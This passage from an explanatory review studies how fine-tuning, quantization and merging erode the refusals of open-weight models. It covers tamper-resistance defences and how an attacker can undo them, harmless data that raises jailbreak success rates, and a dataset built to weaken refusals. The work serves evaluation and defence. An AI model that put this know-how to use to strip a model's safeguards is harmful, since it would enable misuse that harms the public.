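$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}(Lu^2 + v^2)$$

L is the curvature across the valley, and v is the distance left to travel along it. A standard safe step size is 1/L, which multiplies v by 1 − 1/L at each step. Reducing v to 1% of its starting value takes 44 steps if L is 10 and about 4,600 if L is 1,000.

A developer could therefore slow down harmful training by raising the curvature, provided this didn't change the model's answers. A model that multiplies its input x by two weights, a and b, outputs x if both weights are 1, and also if a is 1,000 and b is 0.001. But adding 0.001 to b raises the first model's output by 0.1% and doubles the second's. The second model needs much smaller training steps, and in a large network, steps that small would hardly change the other weights.

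The team's method, SpecDef, does this to whole layers. It greatly strengthens some of the signals passing through a layer and adds another layer that weakens them by the same factor. Treating ten layers of the smaller gpt-oss model took less than 15 seconds. Even when SpecDef multiplied signals by a billion, a Llama model's scores on general tests changed by no more than about one percentage point.

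With a multiplier of 10,000, training a model to restore its knowledge of hazardous biology broke the model within about a dozen steps, whatever the step size. The researchers count this as a success because a broken model is useless to an attacker. Multipliers that are too small can instead speed up harmful training.

SpecDef also blocks harmless training, and simple forms of compression destroy the treated model. The bank couldn't remove the refusals by accident, because its fine-tuning would obviously fail, but it couldn't adapt the model either. SpecDef therefore fails the condition that a durable model should remain trainable. The team suggests that later versions might slow training only on particular kinds of data.

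### The same answers from different weights

SpecDef shows that two models can give the same answers but differ in how well they resist modification. An evaluator could put any number of harmful requests to a Llama model and its SpecDef version and find the same rate of unsafe answers. Yet a few dozen steps of standard fine-tuning would retrain the original model and break the SpecDef version. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to examine the weights or try modifying copies.

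The difference can also work against the bank. Suppose someone removes SpecDef from a model without changing its answers and publishes the result. The new version would still pass the original safety test, although it would be much easier to retrain for harm. Comparing hashes would reveal that the file had changed, but not that the model's safety had become less durable. This version would therefore pass under a plan for permitted changes that relied only on behavioural tests.

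### What an informed attacker has to pay

Removing SpecDef is possible because the property that makes it harmless to users also helps attackers. If a developer can raise the curvature without changing the answers, an attacker who understands the method can lower it again in the same way. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove a limit on what this costs. Let M be the largest factor by which any layer can amplify a signal. By making the model about k times as large, an attacker can reduce M to

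$$M^{1/k}$$

while keeping the outputs the same. If M is a million, doubling the model's size reduces it to 1,000, and tripling the size reduces it to 100.

Choosing a bigger multiplier doesn't solve the developer's problem. To bring M down to a level c at which training works again, the attacker needs k to be about ln M / ln c, so squaring M, say from a million to a trillion, only doubles k. In a test on a small model, restoring normal training took about four times as many weights when the multiplier was 100,000, six times at a million and ten times at ten million. The enlarged model also took longer to train, at 7.5 seconds per step instead of 2.7.

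A second theorem extends the result beyond SpecDef. Under assumptions that the researchers consider standard, such as bounded inputs, a developer can raise curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices, so any defence that relies on raising it without limit is open to the same attack. The researchers also consider other ways to slow training. A developer might try to move the weights far from any harmful setting, but a pretrained model usually starts close to one. The developer could also try to trap the attacker's training in a poor solution, but such traps are rare and hard to find. The researchers conclude that slowing training can't provide a security guarantee, though it can reduce accidents and deter attackers with little skill or money.

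The theorem shows that a certain budget is enough to undo these defences, but not that an attacker needs that much. The researchers argue that cheaper attacks are unlikely but have not proved it, so a developer couldn't use the result to certify a minimum cost. A linear cost also isn't trivial for everyone. Making a very large model ten times larger would put the attack out of reach of most hobbyists, though not of a government.

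### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about the number of training steps and assumes the attacker has something to train on. Deep Ignorance might therefore still be a serious obstacle if the missing knowledge is hard to obtain. The 126-step result doesn't rule this out, because the researchers already had suitable material. A developer who relied on scarcity would need evidence about what attackers can find, and what they can find could change after the model's release.

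Rosati, Zeng and colleagues suggest looking for security in tools such as encryption and hardware that checks what it is running. A developer might release a model that works only on approved chips, or one that stays encrypted while it runs. Casper and colleagues say that current encryption methods are practical only for models with up to tens of millions of weights, far fewer than a modern chat model has. Hardware locks would need specialised chips and a secure system for approving them. Casper and colleagues don't count either arrangement as open-weight release in the usual sense, because users couldn't run the full model independently. The model's safety would depend on both its weights and whoever controlled the chips or keys.

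## How much fine-tuning changes safety, and whether the change can be predicted

Most people who fine-tune a model are not trying to attack it. The bank wants a model that knows its products and writes in its house style. The original checkpoint's certificate could extend to the bank's version if harmless fine-tuning like this left safety roughly unchanged, or changed it by an amount an evaluator could forecast, but it has to lapse if the change is large and unpredictable.

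*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model gave more harmful responses on average after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday requests with ordinary answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts that another team got a similar result with grade-school maths problems. Qi and colleagues saw harm fall slightly between the first and fifth pass through the data, while the other team saw it rise with longer training.

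### One hundred harmless examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, ran the experiment on newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned the released chat model and two copies that they had first given extra safety training, one with 256 examples and the other with 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. They fine-tuned each version on Alpaca, either changing all the weights or training only a LoRA adapter. The table shows attack success rates on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, averaged over two runs.

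| Llama 3.1 8B version | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| With 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| With 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |

With the team's settings, fine-tuning on 100 examples took only 25 weight updates. The two versions with extra safety training both had perfect scores beforehand, but were 26 points apart afterward. The one trained on 256 safety examples ended up worse than the released model, which had started with a worse score. The three checkpoints' original scores were therefore a poor predictor of how they would rank after fine-tuning.

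The figures for changing all the weights come from fairly destructive training, and a bank that tested the resulting models would not deploy them. The released model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after training on 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The LoRA result with 5,000 examples should worry an ordinary user more. The model kept most of its ability, with an MMLU score of 65.3%, but its attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 44.8%. Because the chatbot still worked well, the bank would have no obvious reason to suspect a problem. The same treatment raised a Qwen model's rate only from 7.3% to 9.1%, so a result for one family of models may be little help in predicting the result for another.

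Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that fine-tuning had almost no effect on safety, even on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a LoRA adapter on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples for 250 updates. On a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help), the model's average harm score was 1.01 before training and 1.00 afterwards. In a longer comparison with 1,000 examples, the score on the same test was still only 1.13. These experiments differed from those of Guo and colleagues in their harmful requests, judge and training settings, so it is hard to tell which difference matters most. But "we trained an adapter on harmless data" is clearly too vague a description to base a certificate on.

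### Fine-tuned models that people have published

Laboratory fine-tuning recipes may not resemble what people do in practice. *Safety Direction Adapter* addresses this more directly by measuring fine-tuned models that other people had already published. A keyword search narrowed the roughly 2,700 derivatives mentioned earlier to about 1,300. A language model then checked whether each one's documentation described its task, training method, data and safety. The researchers read the best-documented entries and picked a varied handful, some deliberately unsafe, from the Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B families.

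Each model was compared with the chat model of its family on 15 public benchmarks, using a majority vote of three judges. The benchmarks covered harmful requests, help with hacking, refusal of harmless requests, and general ability. On harmful requests, the eight Llama models were on average 4.9 percentage points less safe than the chat model, and the four Qwen models were 0.7 points safer.

The Llama average is somewhat misleading because one of the eight models is the base model that the chat model was instruction-tuned from, not a derivative of the chat model. It was 17.5 points less safe. Without it, the average drop in safety is 3.1 points and the median is 2.0.

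These changes are much smaller than those Guo and colleagues found by training all the weights, but a certificate has to hold for individual models, and two of the 11 actual fine-tunes lost more than 13 points. One of the two was a coding model. A version whose makers had tried to remove refusals lost only 1.9 points, and one apparently trained on harmful examples lost 2.7. The models' descriptions would therefore have been a poor guide to which ones lost the most safety.

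After being trained to call software functions, a Qwen model scored 18.5 points higher on handling harmful requests safely but about 30 points lower on accepting harmless ones. Part of the apparent safety gain therefore probably came from refusing more requests of all kinds.

The sample can't show what a typical derivative is like because it is small, covers only models with one to two billion weights, and favours makers who write good documentation. These makers may also train more carefully, in which case the average for all published derivatives would be worse.

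### When the benchmark decides the answer

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that researchers often choose fine-tuning settings arbitrarily. A company would choose the settings that made the model best at its job. They therefore trained LoRA adapters for four models on tasks with checkable answers, tried several settings, and kept the most accurate checkpoint for each task. To test safety, they gave the models 1,840 harmful requests from four benchmarks and used Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content, to judge the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers it judged harmful.

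| Model | Before | Maths problems | Science questions with reasoning | Multiple-choice science | Yes/no reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Fine-tuning often changed the rate by only a few points, and in five of the 16 cases the model became safer by this measure. Qwen3 4B started with a high rate and improved on three of the four tasks.

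Whether fine-tuning raised or lowered the unsafe rate could depend on the benchmark, which sets the distribution of requests D. After training on maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model to requests from SORRY-Bench, but more to a set of requests from BeaverTails. If a plan for permitted changes required a derivative to be no less safe than its base, this model would therefore pass or fail depending on which requests the plan listed.

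The measured change in safety also depended on the choice of judge. Llama Guard checks for harmful content, whereas SORRY-Bench's own judge checks for compliance with the request. Over five passes of fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B on Alpaca, measured harmful content fell while measured compliance rose overall. Both results may be right, as in an example from Fraser and colleagues where a fine-tuned Llama model complied with a request for hate speech but produced essentially innocuous text.

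This helps to explain why the two studies, which share several authors, disagree. In the earlier study, Fraser and colleagues counted compliance and found that harm stayed high or kept rising with further training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly counted harmful content and found that safety usually got worse at first and then recovered. When they also counted compliance in the small Llama model, they too found an increase.

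### Answers that make no sense

The two highest figures in the table, 48.7% and 35.8%, are mostly due to errors by the judge, Llama Guard. The models had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and they kept doing so when given harmful requests. For example, a model asked how to forge a prescription might reply "C". Such a reply gives no help with the request, but Llama Guard classified many of these replies as unsafe, probably because its training data contained nothing like them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard was misclassifying the models' lack of ability as unsafe behavior.

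A search for refusal phrases would count this answer as a successful attack, as it would the joke about the car that runs on pizza. A judge that checks whether the answer gives substantial help would count it as safe, which is correct for this answer but doesn't show that the model has kept its refusals. The same model might pick the harmful option if someone rewrote the request as a multiple-choice question. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite research in which harmful requests in that form got past models' refusals.

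They recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is to a language model, alongside safety scores. They used GPT-2, an older model, to measure how predictable each answer was as ordinary text, and found that harm scores for Qwen3 4B tended to rise as the answers became less predictable. They also suggest putting safety questions in the format of the task the model was trained for. For example, an evaluator could check whether a model that sorts the bank's complaints into categories mishandles those about fraud.

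Lost coherence could also have affected the results of Guo and colleagues. When they fine-tuned all the weights of the released Llama model, its attack success rate was slightly lower after 5,000 examples than after 100. Its MMLU score after 5,000 examples was close to chance, so the model may have become worse at giving harmful answers that their judge would recognise.

### The same recipe, five times

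Suppose the bank fine-tunes its model and gets a good test result, then repeats the process a month later with the same data, settings, benchmark and judge. Fraser and colleagues tried to find out how similar the second result would be.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B with LoRA on Alpaca and Dolly, running each combination five times. The five runs differed only in their random seed, which determines things like the order in which the model sees the examples. The researchers saved the model after every pass through the data and tested each copy on 440 harmful requests. Fine-tuning raised harm substantially in every combination, but the amount varied between runs. After four passes through Dolly, one Llama run complied with 73% of the requests and another with 82%, a difference of about 40 requests.

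Some of the variation came from randomness during testing. Models usually pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of 0.7, five tests of the same fine-tuned model gave noticeably different scores, and the spread was generally wider than for the original model. A temperature of zero removes this randomness, so the differences that remained came from training.

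This matters most for certificates that cover a recipe. An evaluator who approves "LoRA on customer records with these settings" after testing one run has tested only one derivative, and the next may be nine points worse. Certifying each finished model avoids that problem but requires testing every one. It also lets the bank cheat, perhaps unintentionally. If the bank trains five copies and deploys the one with the best score, that score will be partly luck, so the bank would need to test the chosen copy again on fresh requests.

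### How harmless training could reach sensitive weights

Surprisingly, training on harmless data affects refusals. Suppose a model has eight billion weights and its safe behaviour is sensitive to changes in 100 directions, where a direction is a particular combination of weight changes. A random update would have only about one 80-millionth of its squared length in those directions. Real updates aren't random, but one might still expect training on customer service to leave refusals unchanged.

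Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose that training can start out harmlessly and then bend towards the sensitive directions. A model with just two weights illustrates how. Let u be a weight that doesn't affect safety and v one that does, both starting at zero, and let the error on the new task be

$$L(u,v) = -u - c\,uv$$

where c is a positive constant. At the start, changing v makes no difference to the error, because u is zero. The first step of training therefore changes only u. But once u is above zero, raising v also reduces the error, so training begins to raise it. After a short training time t, u is about t and v is about ct²/2. If moving v costs safety λv²/2, where λ measures how sensitive safety is to v, the total cost is about

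$$\frac{\lambda c^2 t^4}{8}$$

Doubling the training time makes the damage 16 times as large, so someone who checked only the first few steps would see almost no harm and might conclude that the training was safe.

Springer and colleagues prove a result of this form for large models that meet three conditions, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning error at the original checkpoint. Let F be the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly small weight changes in each direction alter the probabilities of the model's safe answers, and let P pick out the part of any change that lies in the d most sensitive directions. The conditions are:

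1. Sensitivity is concentrated. Each of the d directions has a sensitivity of at least λ, and all the others together add up to no more than a small number ε.
2. Training starts out almost at right angles to the sensitive directions, so that ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning error pushes training towards them, so that ‖F^½ P(∇g)g‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ.

In the two-weight example, (∇g)g is the push that u gives to v, and γ equals c√λ. When the conditions hold, the movement into the sensitive directions, weighted by their sensitivity, is at least

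$$\frac{\gamma}{2}t^2 - \varepsilon t - O(t^3)$$

The last term stands for effects that grow with the cube of training time. The bound is negative until t passes 2ε/γ, so it is useful only after that point and only while the cubic effects remain small. The theorem guarantees that such a period exists if ε is small enough, but not that it lasts as long as a real fine-tuning run.

Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety under these conditions "structurally inevitable", but the conditions may not hold. They found good evidence for the first condition in two small models, whose sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions. They did not measure the third, which the argument relies on most, because the calculation required too much compute. The proof also assumes that the original model behaves exactly as its developers wanted, although they say a weaker assumption would be enough.

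Their results are less uniform than the theory might suggest. They used LoRA to fine-tune a Llama model with three billion weights on chat summaries and on maths problems. Its harm score was 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after training on either task. When they changed all the weights instead, the score rose to 1.77 with chat summaries and 1.38 with maths problems.

Guo and colleagues provide some indirect support for the idea that fine-tuning disturbs a few sensitive directions and leaves most of what the model had learned about harm intact, because the damage they found was easy to reverse. After harmless fine-tuning, their Llama model still carried an internal signal for refusal, but a stronger signal for compliance overrode it near the output. Copying the final layer's activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one recovered 97% of the lost preference for refusing. Ten safety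 examples were also enough to restore the model's refusals.

However, they also found that extra safety training made refusals roughly a hundred times less sensitive to small weight changes across most layers. Fine-tuning then made the last layer about 11 times more sensitive. If sensitivity can change that much during training, an evaluator who measured it only at the original checkpoint could badly underestimate the danger.

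The theory also casts doubt on some defences. Several methods try to keep fine-tuning away from sensitive directions, but one that checked only the first update would miss the later bend. A method that removed the sensitive part of every update would stop v from moving at all in the two-weight example. But Springer and colleagues argue that the sensitive directions in a real model rotate during training, so the method would have to keep finding them again. The certified regions described earlier avoid this problem because they limit where the weights end up, whichever route training takes.

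### Predicting the loss from the training data

If some harmless datasets do more damage than others, the bank might be able to screen its records before training. An experiment by Fraser and colleagues suggests that the choice of data matters. They had Llama 3.2 1B write its own answers to the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then fine-tuned it on them. Harm rose far less than with the original answers, and it fell after one pass through the Dolly questions. The training procedure was the same, so most of the damage must have come from content or formatting in the original answers that was new to the model.

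Screening for harmful content would not identify the dangerous examples. *Safety Offset Learning* describes a dataset designed to weaken refusals without including anything harmful. Llama Guard flagged none of it, yet training on it raised the harm score of Llama 3.1 8B to 2.82, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary data. The bank's records are unlikely to contain examples designed this way, but a dataset it downloads might.

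Other researchers have looked for examples whose gradients conflict with safety, meaning that learning from them pushes the weights in a harmful direction. Guo and colleagues tested two published ways of finding such examples. With the first, training the released Llama model on the 100 examples that conflicted least produced an attack success rate of 53%, which is still unsafe but lower than the 76% for random examples. With the second, the examples selected as safer produced a higher attack success rate than random ones in the version with 10,000 safety examples, at 71% compared with 63%.

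Springer and colleagues propose an overlap score, which adds up how far fine-tuning moved the weights in each direction, counting movement more heavily in directions to which safety is more sensitive. When fine-tuning changed all the weights, the score mostly separated harmless datasets from dangerous ones, but it failed on one set of examples that another team had picked out as risky. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harm. The formula uses the change in the weights, so the bank would have to fine-tune the model before calculating the score, although Springer and colleagues present it as a way to assess risk before deployment from the dataset and a sensitivity matrix calculated in advance.

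A simpler measurement of the finished model also works poorly. *Safety Direction Adapter* compared the internal direction associated with refusal in each derivative with the one in its base model. The two directions ranged from almost identical to having little in common, but their similarity was only weakly related to how much the derivative had deteriorated overall. For example, the coding model that lost more than 13 points on safety had a direction very close to the original.

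The most successful method so far is the one that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. They trained one copy of a model on harmful examples and another on safety preferences, and recorded how the weights changed in each. These two changes served as a danger direction and a safety direction. To score a harmless example z, they calculated the weight change ΔW that a single training step on it would cause, and compared it with both directions:

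$$\text{score}(z) = \sum_m \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z)\rVert},\; \hat V_{\text{danger},m} - \hat V_{\text{safety},m} \right\rangle$$

The sum runs over the parts m of the model that fine-tuning changes, and the hats mean each direction has length one. A high score means learning from the example moves the model more towards the dangerous copy than towards the safe one. Dividing by the length of ΔW stops examples with short answers from getting high scores just because they cause large updates.

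To test the scores, the team sorted a dataset into five groups of 1,000 examples, from riskiest to safest, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each. For Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca, with one choice of danger direction, the attack success rates were 65.8%, 27.3%, 25.5%, 9.6% and 0.4%. Across three models, two datasets and two danger directions, the rates fell in the predicted order in 10 of 12 cases. A random ordering of five groups has a 1 in 120 chance of being right. Five earlier methods, each tested on six combinations of model and dataset, got the order right in two of 30 attempts.

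The ranking also carried over to other models to some extent. Scores from Qwen3 8B put the groups in the right order for a Qwen model four times as large. They also ordered the groups correctly for Llama 3.1 8B, but the group they ranked safest still produced an attack success rate of 28%. With scores from the Llama model itself, the safest group never exceeded 14%.

The bank could use such scores to remove its riskiest records before training, or a plan for permitted changes could require it to. But the scores only rank records by risk. Training on the riskiest fifth of Alpaca, scored with the same danger direction, led to an attack success rate of 66% in Llama 3.1 and 30% in Llama 2, and an evaluator could not have predicted either rate from the scores alone.

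Forecasting is harder still because safety does not decline steadily during training. Wang and colleagues tracked Qwen3 8B during fine-tuning on 5,000 Dolly examples. Its weights moved quickly in the danger direction at first, but its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, and the score dropped below 1. Extrapolating from the halfway point would have predicted a mild loss. To turn a ranking into a reliable forecast, the bank would have to fine-tune several copies on different groups of records and test each one, which is more work than testing the single model it wants to deploy.

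## How much compression and merging change safety

An evaluator might expect quantization and merging to change safety less than fine-tuning does, or at least more predictably, because neither teaches a model a new task. There is also a strict limit on how far the rounding in quantization can move each weight.

### A limit on the weights

Suppose a tool replaces each weight w with the nearest of 16 evenly spaced levels from −a to a. The levels are 2a/15 apart, so no weight in that range can be more than half that distance from one. If ŵ is the rounded weight, then

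$$|\hat w - w| \le \frac{a}{15}$$

If a is 0.3, for example, no weight changes by more than 0.02. Using 8 bits gives 256 levels and makes the limit 17 times smaller.

A small limit on each weight is not a small limit on what the model does, because a model adds up thousands of weights at every step. Take a sum of 4,096 weights, each multiplied by an input of 1 or −1. If the rounding errors are random and spread evenly within the limit, they mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by about

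$$\sqrt{4096} \cdot \frac{a}{15\sqrt{3}} \approx 2.5a$$

If the changes to the weights all push the sum in the same direction, it moves by 273a. The limit on each weight's change is the same whether or not they all push the same way, and the altered sum then feeds into the next layer. A certified region of weights would turn that limit into a guarantee about behaviour, but nobody has a useful certified region for a full-sized chat model.

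A small change in the weights can also alter an early word in an answer, and therefore everything after it. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, saw this even at 8 bits. In a test that forced three small models to start complying with harmful requests, most of the 8-bit copies' answers differed from the originals'. A judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of the requests, but these changes largely cancelled out, and no model's overall rate moved by more than 1.2 percentage points. An evaluator comparing single answers would have found many apparent safety failures that had little effect on the overall rate.

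### Different methods, different losses

In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compressed Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with four methods, and all four made the models less safe. But three of the methods also fine-tune the model. One of these, QLoRA, produced an attack success rate of about 42% in Llama at both 8 and 4 bits, even with harmless training data. Halving the precision made almost no difference, so most of that damage probably came from the fine-tuning.

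AWQ, the fourth method, compresses the model without fine-tuning it. The team tested it under six settings for how randomly the model picks tokens, because changing these settings can itself weaken refusals. In the worst case for Llama, the success rate rose from 25.1% to 42.4% at 4 bits. The paper also lists 0.3% for the uncompressed model, but that test didn't alter the settings, so comparing it with 42.4% would greatly exaggerate AWQ's effect. Gemma's rate rose by 6 to 8 points.

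Averaged over the six settings, Llama's rate rose by 11.8 points at 4 bits and by 10.0 points at 8 bits. Such similar increases are odd if rounding error is the cause, because the errors should be far smaller at 8 bits. Precision mattered more in a separate comparison, where the success rate on Llama quantized with AWQ rose from 10.5% at 8 bits to 17.4% at 4, 29.5% at 3 and 38.6% at 2.

Kadadekar compared more methods, on six models with up to seven billion weights, and looked for hidden failures. In these, the refusal rate fell by at least 10 points while a standard measure of answer quality fell by no more than 2. The table covers the 45 compressed versions. The first six formats are for llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, and the digit in each name is roughly the number of bits per weight. AWQ and GPTQ are both 4-bit methods here.

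| Format | Versions tested | Hidden failures | Largest change in refusal rate, by AI judge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 2 (one borderline) | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

Whether compression seriously reduced safety therefore depended on the method and the model. The llama.cpp formats hardly changed refusals down to about 4 bits, while AWQ and GPTQ often did great damage to safety at similar precision. On the measure used to define a hidden failure, AWQ and GPTQ lowered Llama 3.2 1B's score by more than 60 points, Llama 3.2 3B's by just over 20, and Mistral 7B's by between 12 and 16.

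The evidence that AWQ and GPTQ are unsafe is mixed. Kaya also applied both to Llama 3.2 3B and tested the copies on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past refusals. The AWQ copy complied about as often as the original, and the GPTQ copy complied 5 points less often. Kadadekar had used plainer requests and different software, and it is unclear which of these explains the disagreement. A certificate that permitted "4-bit AWQ" would cover copies that behave very differently.

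### The same amount of rounding in another pattern

Kaya set out to explain why such audits disagree. Refusals may be fragile, so that any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding would push a given model in the same direction. Or the effect may depend on exactly which weights rounding raises and which it lowers.

To separate these explanations, Kaya first measured how ordinary 4-bit rounding affected three models with three to four billion weights. One test gave the model the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to each of 562 harmful requests and checked whether it continued. The other used 400 jailbreaks and let the model start its own answer.

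In the first test, Qwen2.5 3B's rate of harmful answers rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreaks, down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya then built altered copies of the first two models. If W is the original weights and E is the rounding errors, the 4-bit model has weights W + E. A mirror copy has weights W − E, so each weight moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. In other copies, Kaya shuffled the errors among nearby weights or replaced them with random noise of matching size. The table shows the difference in percentage points between each copy's rate of harmful compliance and the original's.

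| Copy | Qwen2.5 3B, answer started for it | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image of the errors | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six shuffled or random copies | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| MXFP4, another 4-bit format | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| 8-bit | +0.7 | −1.3 |

The most informative comparison is with the mirror copy, which satisfies the same limit on every weight as the real 4-bit copy but has an estimated effect of the opposite sign in both models. Neither mirror result is statistically significant, but each differs clearly from the result for ordinary rounding. Kaya also scaled the errors to half and twice their real size, and the effect grew roughly in proportion. Both findings suggest that the pattern of errors determines the direction of the change.

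The random copies are less conclusive because there were only six for each model and they varied widely. One set of random noise raised Llama's compliance by 6.5 points, while one shuffled copy lowered it by 7.3. Llama's three shuffled copies averaged nearly half the real effect, so part of its response may not depend on the exact pattern. The size of Qwen's change is also uncertain. Kaya labelled a sample of answers by hand and estimated an increase of 19 points instead of 6, mainly because the automatic judge often missed answers that began to comply but soon broke off.

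If the exact rounding errors matter, a developer can't certify 4-bit copies as a class, but it can test particular ones. Simple rounding always produces the same file from the same checkpoint, tool and settings. The developer could therefore make the most popular compressed versions itself, test them and publish their hashes. That would help someone who runs a compressed copy of the original model on a laptop, but not the bank, which compresses its model after fine-tuning and so gets different rounding errors.

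Testing only the full-precision model is also risky because unsafe behaviour can lie dormant in it and appear only after quantization.

### What quality scores miss

Compressing Llama 3.2 1B with AWQ raised its main quality score by 8 points in Kadadekar's study, even as its refusals collapsed. Quality was measured by comparing answers with reference texts and checking their coherence. For all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, versions with higher quality scores tended to be safer in some models and less safe in others, so a relationship found in one model could mislead someone compressing another.

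Kaya used a different check, which measured how likely each copy was to produce the original model's answers to harmless requests. MXFP4 did worst on this check in all three models, yet it left Qwen2.5 3B's safety almost unchanged in the first test. The Llama copy with half-sized rounding errors was almost indistinguishable from the original on harmless text, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks was already 5.8 points lower.

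Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, also argue that perplexity, a measure of text prediction, is a poor guide to safety. They compressed the model's weights and intermediate values to 4 bits. Their results support the argument only weakly, because among the four best existing methods on Llama 3.1 8B, those with lower perplexity always had higher safety scores. They measured safety with SafetyBench, which scores how accurately a model answers questions about safety, so it may track general ability more closely than a test of refusals would.

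A good quality score can't replace a safety test, but a very bad one is still a useful warning. Kaya excluded a GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5 3B from the study because it was so badly broken, and Kadadekar found two Qwen copies in which quality and safety collapsed together.

Looking inside the model has not provided a shortcut either. Kadadekar found that the internal direction associated with refusal was almost unchanged in every AWQ and GPTQ copy examined, including those that had mostly stopped refusing. The wording of refusals was a better signal. Models that had lost safety tended to open their refusals in more varied ways, and a score based on this flagged all ten hidden failures while clearing 23 of the 45 versions. However, Kadadekar tuned the score on those same 45 versions and says it would need recalibrating for other software. It also requires giving the model harmful requests and reading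 its answers, which is already most of a safety test.

### Compressing a model without losing its refusals

One remedy for quantization that doesn't account for safety is to repair the compressed model afterwards. Chen and colleagues give the same prompts to the original model and the compressed copy, then train the copy to prefer the original's answers to its own. Their method, Q-resafe, estimates which weights matter most for safety and changes only those. In one test on 4-bit Llama 2, the attack success rate fell from 42.2% to 1.8% when the method could change 60% of the weights, and to 13.9% when it could change 20%.

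The repaired copy has gone through another round of training, so it needs its own test. Chen and colleagues also tried a version without training, which keeps the important weights at 16 bits and compresses the rest. This version nearly matched the original model's safety in every setting they tried. But if they used their usual setting here, which treats 60% of the weights as important, the model would average 11.2 bits per weight and lose most of the saving from compression.

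Wee and colleagues instead build safety into the compression. Before rounding, they multiply a layer's weights by a matrix and its inputs by the inverse, so that the layer's output stays the same. For instance, a tool could double a weight and halve its input. The answers don't change at full precision, but the rounding errors do, so the team can search for a matrix whose errors do less harm to safety. The search minimises

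$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{chat}} \,\|\, p_{\text{4-bit}}) - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_{\text{4-bit}})$$

KL measures how far apart two sets of token probabilities are. The first term pulls the compressed model towards the chat model and is computed only over the chat model's most likely tokens. The second term pushes the compressed model away from the base model, which had no safety training, and is computed only over the tokens where the chat and base models differ most. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms and is 0.75 in the main experiments.

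On Llama 3.1 8B, the full-precision chat model scored 62.6% on SafetyBench, compared with 57.5% using the best existing method and 60.1% using the new one. The gain over the best existing method was under one point on Llama 2 and Qwen2. The new method took about 26 minutes for Llama 2 7B, compared with 22 minutes for the method it builds on, so it is fast enough to use routinely. It has not yet been tested for whether it preserves refusals as well as correct answers about safety.

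### When the average of two safe models is unsafe

Unlike rounding, merging has no fixed limit on how far it can move a model's weights, because the two parent models can be any distance apart. Even if both parents are safe, the model halfway between them may not be.

Suppose a model detects harmful requests with a signal of strength 1 and passes it through two weights, u and v. It refuses if the product uv is greater than 0.5. One parent has u = v = 1, and the other has u = v = −1. In the second parent, each weight reverses the signal, so the two reversals cancel. Both parents have a product of 1 and refuse correctly. At the midpoint, both weights are 0, the signal disappears, and the merged model answers every harmful request. If the second parent's share is λ, then

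$$uv = (1 - 2\lambda)^2$$

and the merge is unsafe for any share between about 15% and 85%.

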